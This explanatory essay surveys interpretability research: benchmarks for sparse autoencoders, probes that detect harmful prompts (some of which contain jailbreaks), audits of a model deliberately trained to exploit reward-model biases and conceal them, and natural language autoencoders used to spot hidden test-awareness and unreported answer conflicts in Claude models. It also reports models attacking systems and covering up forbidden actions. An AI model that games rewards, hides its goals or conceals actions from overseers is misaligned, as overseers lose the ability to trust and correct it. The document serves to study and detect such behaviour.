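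SAEBench tested more than 200 newly trained dictionaries of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. It also tested public dictionaries with up to a million features. In the usual range of 40 to 200 active features per token, the Matryoshka design scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the last two in the table. Its lead grew with dictionary size. But it reconstructed activations slightly worse than the other designs, so anyone choosing by reconstruction would have rejected it.

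The structure of Matryoshka dictionaries probably explains both results. Each dictionary has smaller ones nested inside it, and training requires every one of them to reconstruct the activations using only its own features. A general feature in the smallest dictionary therefore has to activate even in cases that a more specific feature in a larger dictionary covers. This makes absorption less likely but also reduces accuracy somewhat.

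Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains in reconstruction don't reliably carry over to practical performance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on a separate set of experiments, likewise warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to the tasks people care about. Still, SAEBench mostly ranks dictionaries against each other. On several of its tasks, simpler methods beat all the dictionaries, but the researchers kept those tasks to cover more kinds of behaviour. Many scores also depend strongly on how many features are active per token, so a new design can look better just because it uses more of them. The researchers therefore recommend comparing designs at 20 to 200 active features.

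### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 its interpretability team tested whether they were competitive on a task that people outside the field cared about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect prompts to Gemma 2 9B in which the user wants help with something harmful. The usual tool for this is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples:

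$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)$$

Training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ from the labels, and $\sigma$ again turns the result into a probability. The version with features uses only a small set $K$ of them:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in K} w_i f_i(\mathbf{x}) + b\Big)$$

The team expected the second version to work better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that can use every number in $\mathbf{x}$.

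To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts from public collections. Some of the harmful prompts included a *jailbreak*, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The hard test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking harmless prompts that the probes had never seen. The score is the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher probability of being harmful than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

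| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Drop when trained on a public dictionary's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop after extra dictionary training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The linear probe was nearly perfect on every set of prompts. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 features together fit them and also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chats closed about half the gap.

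The last two rows show that the choice of features isn't the only problem, since a probe on the reconstruction can use all the features. A drop of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, instead of one in 1,000. On familiar prompts, the drop is too small for anyone to have noticed that the reconstruction had lost something important.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the features did worse. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even an ideal dictionary would work poorly. The dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may have equally good features for the accidental patterns, so that limiting the number of features gives no protection against them.

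One reader objected in the comments that the test started from a human definition of harm. If the model uses a slightly different concept, a feature could match that concept exactly and still do worse on labels written by people. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. The objection is fair if the result is taken to measure how well features describe the model. It matters less to someone who needs a harm detector, because the probe works better than the features.

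The result also fits a wider pattern. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested features in conditions that should favour them, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. Features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues cite other negative results on unlearning and steering. They stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

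### Detection or discovery?

The features did help DeepMind's team in a way that the scores don't show. The researchers noticed that one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team removed this and similar differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe's success partly depended on fixing a problem that the features had revealed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that a linear probe can also reveal such problems if someone reads the ordinary texts it scores highest.

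Several people who replied to the DeepMind post thought detection was the wrong test. One argued that training without labels is meant to teach us something new, whereas a probe can only find what its labels already mark. A member of the DeepMind team agreed that most of the impressive uses of features were in making discoveries and suggesting hypotheses. He leaned towards making this the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments either way.

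Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that even if an autoencoder split the activations perfectly into concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the features are. He also pointed out that a simple method's success often counts against interpretability in general, because it shows that the job didn't require looking inside the model.

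Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unsuspected problems. He expects more from cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. In the example with professors and nurses, the best remedy would be biographies of male nurses and female professors. If none exist, someone can still read the descriptions of the features that the classifier uses and switch off those about gender. However, deleting gendered words also worked well on this task. Marks says this makes him less confident in the method for harder cases, though he still thinks the argument for it is sound. Another reader asked whether such cases come up in practice, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put that effort into collecting the missing data instead.

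By the end of the year, DeepMind's team had based its whole interpretability programme on task results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They were disappointed with the progress of that work, including their own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps. They now recommend choosing a *proxy task*, such as working out a model's hidden goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They also recommend starting with the simplest methods, including just reading what the model writes, and designing new ones only when those fail.

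### A model with a secret

Audits come closest to the kind of discovery that defenders of features have in mind, because the investigators don't know what is wrong with the model and so can't train a probe for it. Someone else plants the problem in secret, so that the investigators' findings can be checked against a known answer.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about *reward models*, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases in these systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited some of the other five, so it had learned a general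 aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, trick prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. Features helped, but Marks later conceded that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative.

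Follow-up work raised the possibility that the features had been doing much the same thing as the search. Another Anthropic team replaced the human investigators with an agent. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the agent succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may have been a complicated way to retrieve the incriminating documents. Such a method would be of little use for finding a problem that no document mentions.

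### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a method that uses no dictionary. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one list of activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. A sparse autoencoder has to express every activation with a fixed set of features, whereas the verbalizer can write any text, and nobody has to work out from examples what a feature means.

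Training takes two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of each one. Both models train on these guesses, because without this start the verbalizer writes nonsense.
2. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation and gets a higher reward for those from which the reconstructor comes closer. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the texts.

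The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The first stage scores about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8.

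This score doesn't reward true statements. The two models could in principle develop a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which rules out a code that depends on exact wording. But false statements could still consistently stand for particular activations, since their meaning survives translation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that this can happen. When researchers trained an NLA for a small open model from implausible guesses instead of sensible ones, it reconstructed activations nearly as well, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

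The Claude NLAs started from sensible guesses, but they make false claims at a substantial rate, and further training doesn't reduce that rate. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general subject are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at several tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to verify individual claims. These error rates are for claims about the input, which a reader can check against the passage. Nobody has measured how often the texts are wrong about the model's "thoughts", which can't be checked that way.

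### Checking what the texts said about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, mostly to form hypotheses to check by other means. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA texts referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data. This is the strongest of the cases because the training data is evidence independent of the NLA.

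In another case, the testers rigged the model's calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and the researchers confirmed this hypothesis by tracing the effects of sparse autoencoder features. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the calculator's output.

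The researchers can also edit an NLA text and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude was about to rhyme with "grab it", the text mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference between the results. This produced a rhyme about a mouse or a house roughly half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The text therefore captured some of what influences the rhyme, but far from all of it.

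It is harder to check whether the model suspects it is being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the response if the NLA text for any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. As a control, they checked 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work and flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

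With 50 chances per response, even rare errors add up. If the grader wrongly flags a share $q$ of the texts, the share of responses it wrongly flags is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{50}$$

An error rate of 0.1% is enough to produce a result of 5%. The control result, two out of 50, suggests that the real error rate is no higher than that, but it is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so a result slightly above 5% is weak evidence. Changing the conditions gives better evidence. The flags became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and rarer when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic never raised the rate and often lowered it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, and don't take a rate of 20% to mean that the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

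### The automated audit

To find out whether NLAs help an investigator, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden objective. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited it using different combinations of conversation, a sparse autoencoder, an NLA, and a search of the training data. The researchers trained the autoencoder and the NLA on general text without the invented documents. They counted an audit as a success if the agent's report established that the model had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

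Agents with an NLA could succeed without any access to the training data. A typical agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA texts that described this as a known bias of reward models. The NLA also improved the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any combination of tools. It had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

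Simple search still did best in one condition, when agents could search only the text from the first stage of training. They soon searched for "reward model" and found the documents, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could search everything did worse, because they looked mainly in the later stages, where they expected the cause to be.

Several choices favoured the NLA. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the secret, although its training text didn't. This is reasonable, because an auditor of a real model would do the same, but an autoencoder has no such advantage. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and in a real audit nobody would know in advance which layer to pick. The researchers also extended the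 grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. The agent with an NLA did not find significantly more of the biases, but it was better at explaining what they had in common.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million tokens, which is about the practical limit. The second stage of training for an open 27-billion-parameter model took 16 GPUs a day and a half. A sparse autoencoder takes far less compute to run on every token, and neurons need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods, and that they help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

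### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction since the company built the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lindsey (3 December 2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the past year has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

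One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that models have already misbehaved outside the laboratory, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and someone then has to find out why. That investigator needs the right explanation for one incident and can use features, neurons, NLAs or a search of the training data to get it.

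### The features that no task uses

A successful investigation provides almost no evidence about the features it didn't use, because it would have succeeded whether or not they made sense. Those are nearly all of the dictionary. SAEBench's removal test zeroes 20 features out of about 65,000, or 0.03%. Suppose that investigators solved 100 cases with the largest Claude dictionary and used a different 1,000 features in each. They would have used 100,000 of its roughly 12 million live features, less than 1%. These wouldn't be a random sample either, because investigators pick features that seem clear and relevant.

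A failure, like a success, is evidence only about the task tested. The harmful-intent experiment shows that some public dictionaries lack good features for harmful intent, as one group of datasets defines it. Those dictionaries may still have excellent features for chemistry or French grammar.

How much this matters depends on what people wanted from features. Marks has long thought that if interpretability can ever be useful, rough and partial interpretability should be useful already, and successful audits support that view. Others hoped for *enumerative safety*, a plan to list everything a model represents and check that nothing on the list is dangerous. For them, finding a useful feature in one audit provides little evidence about the millions that nobody examined. To evaluate a whole dictionary through tasks, researchers would have to sample features at random and then find a task for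 each one, instead of starting with a task and searching for features that suit it.
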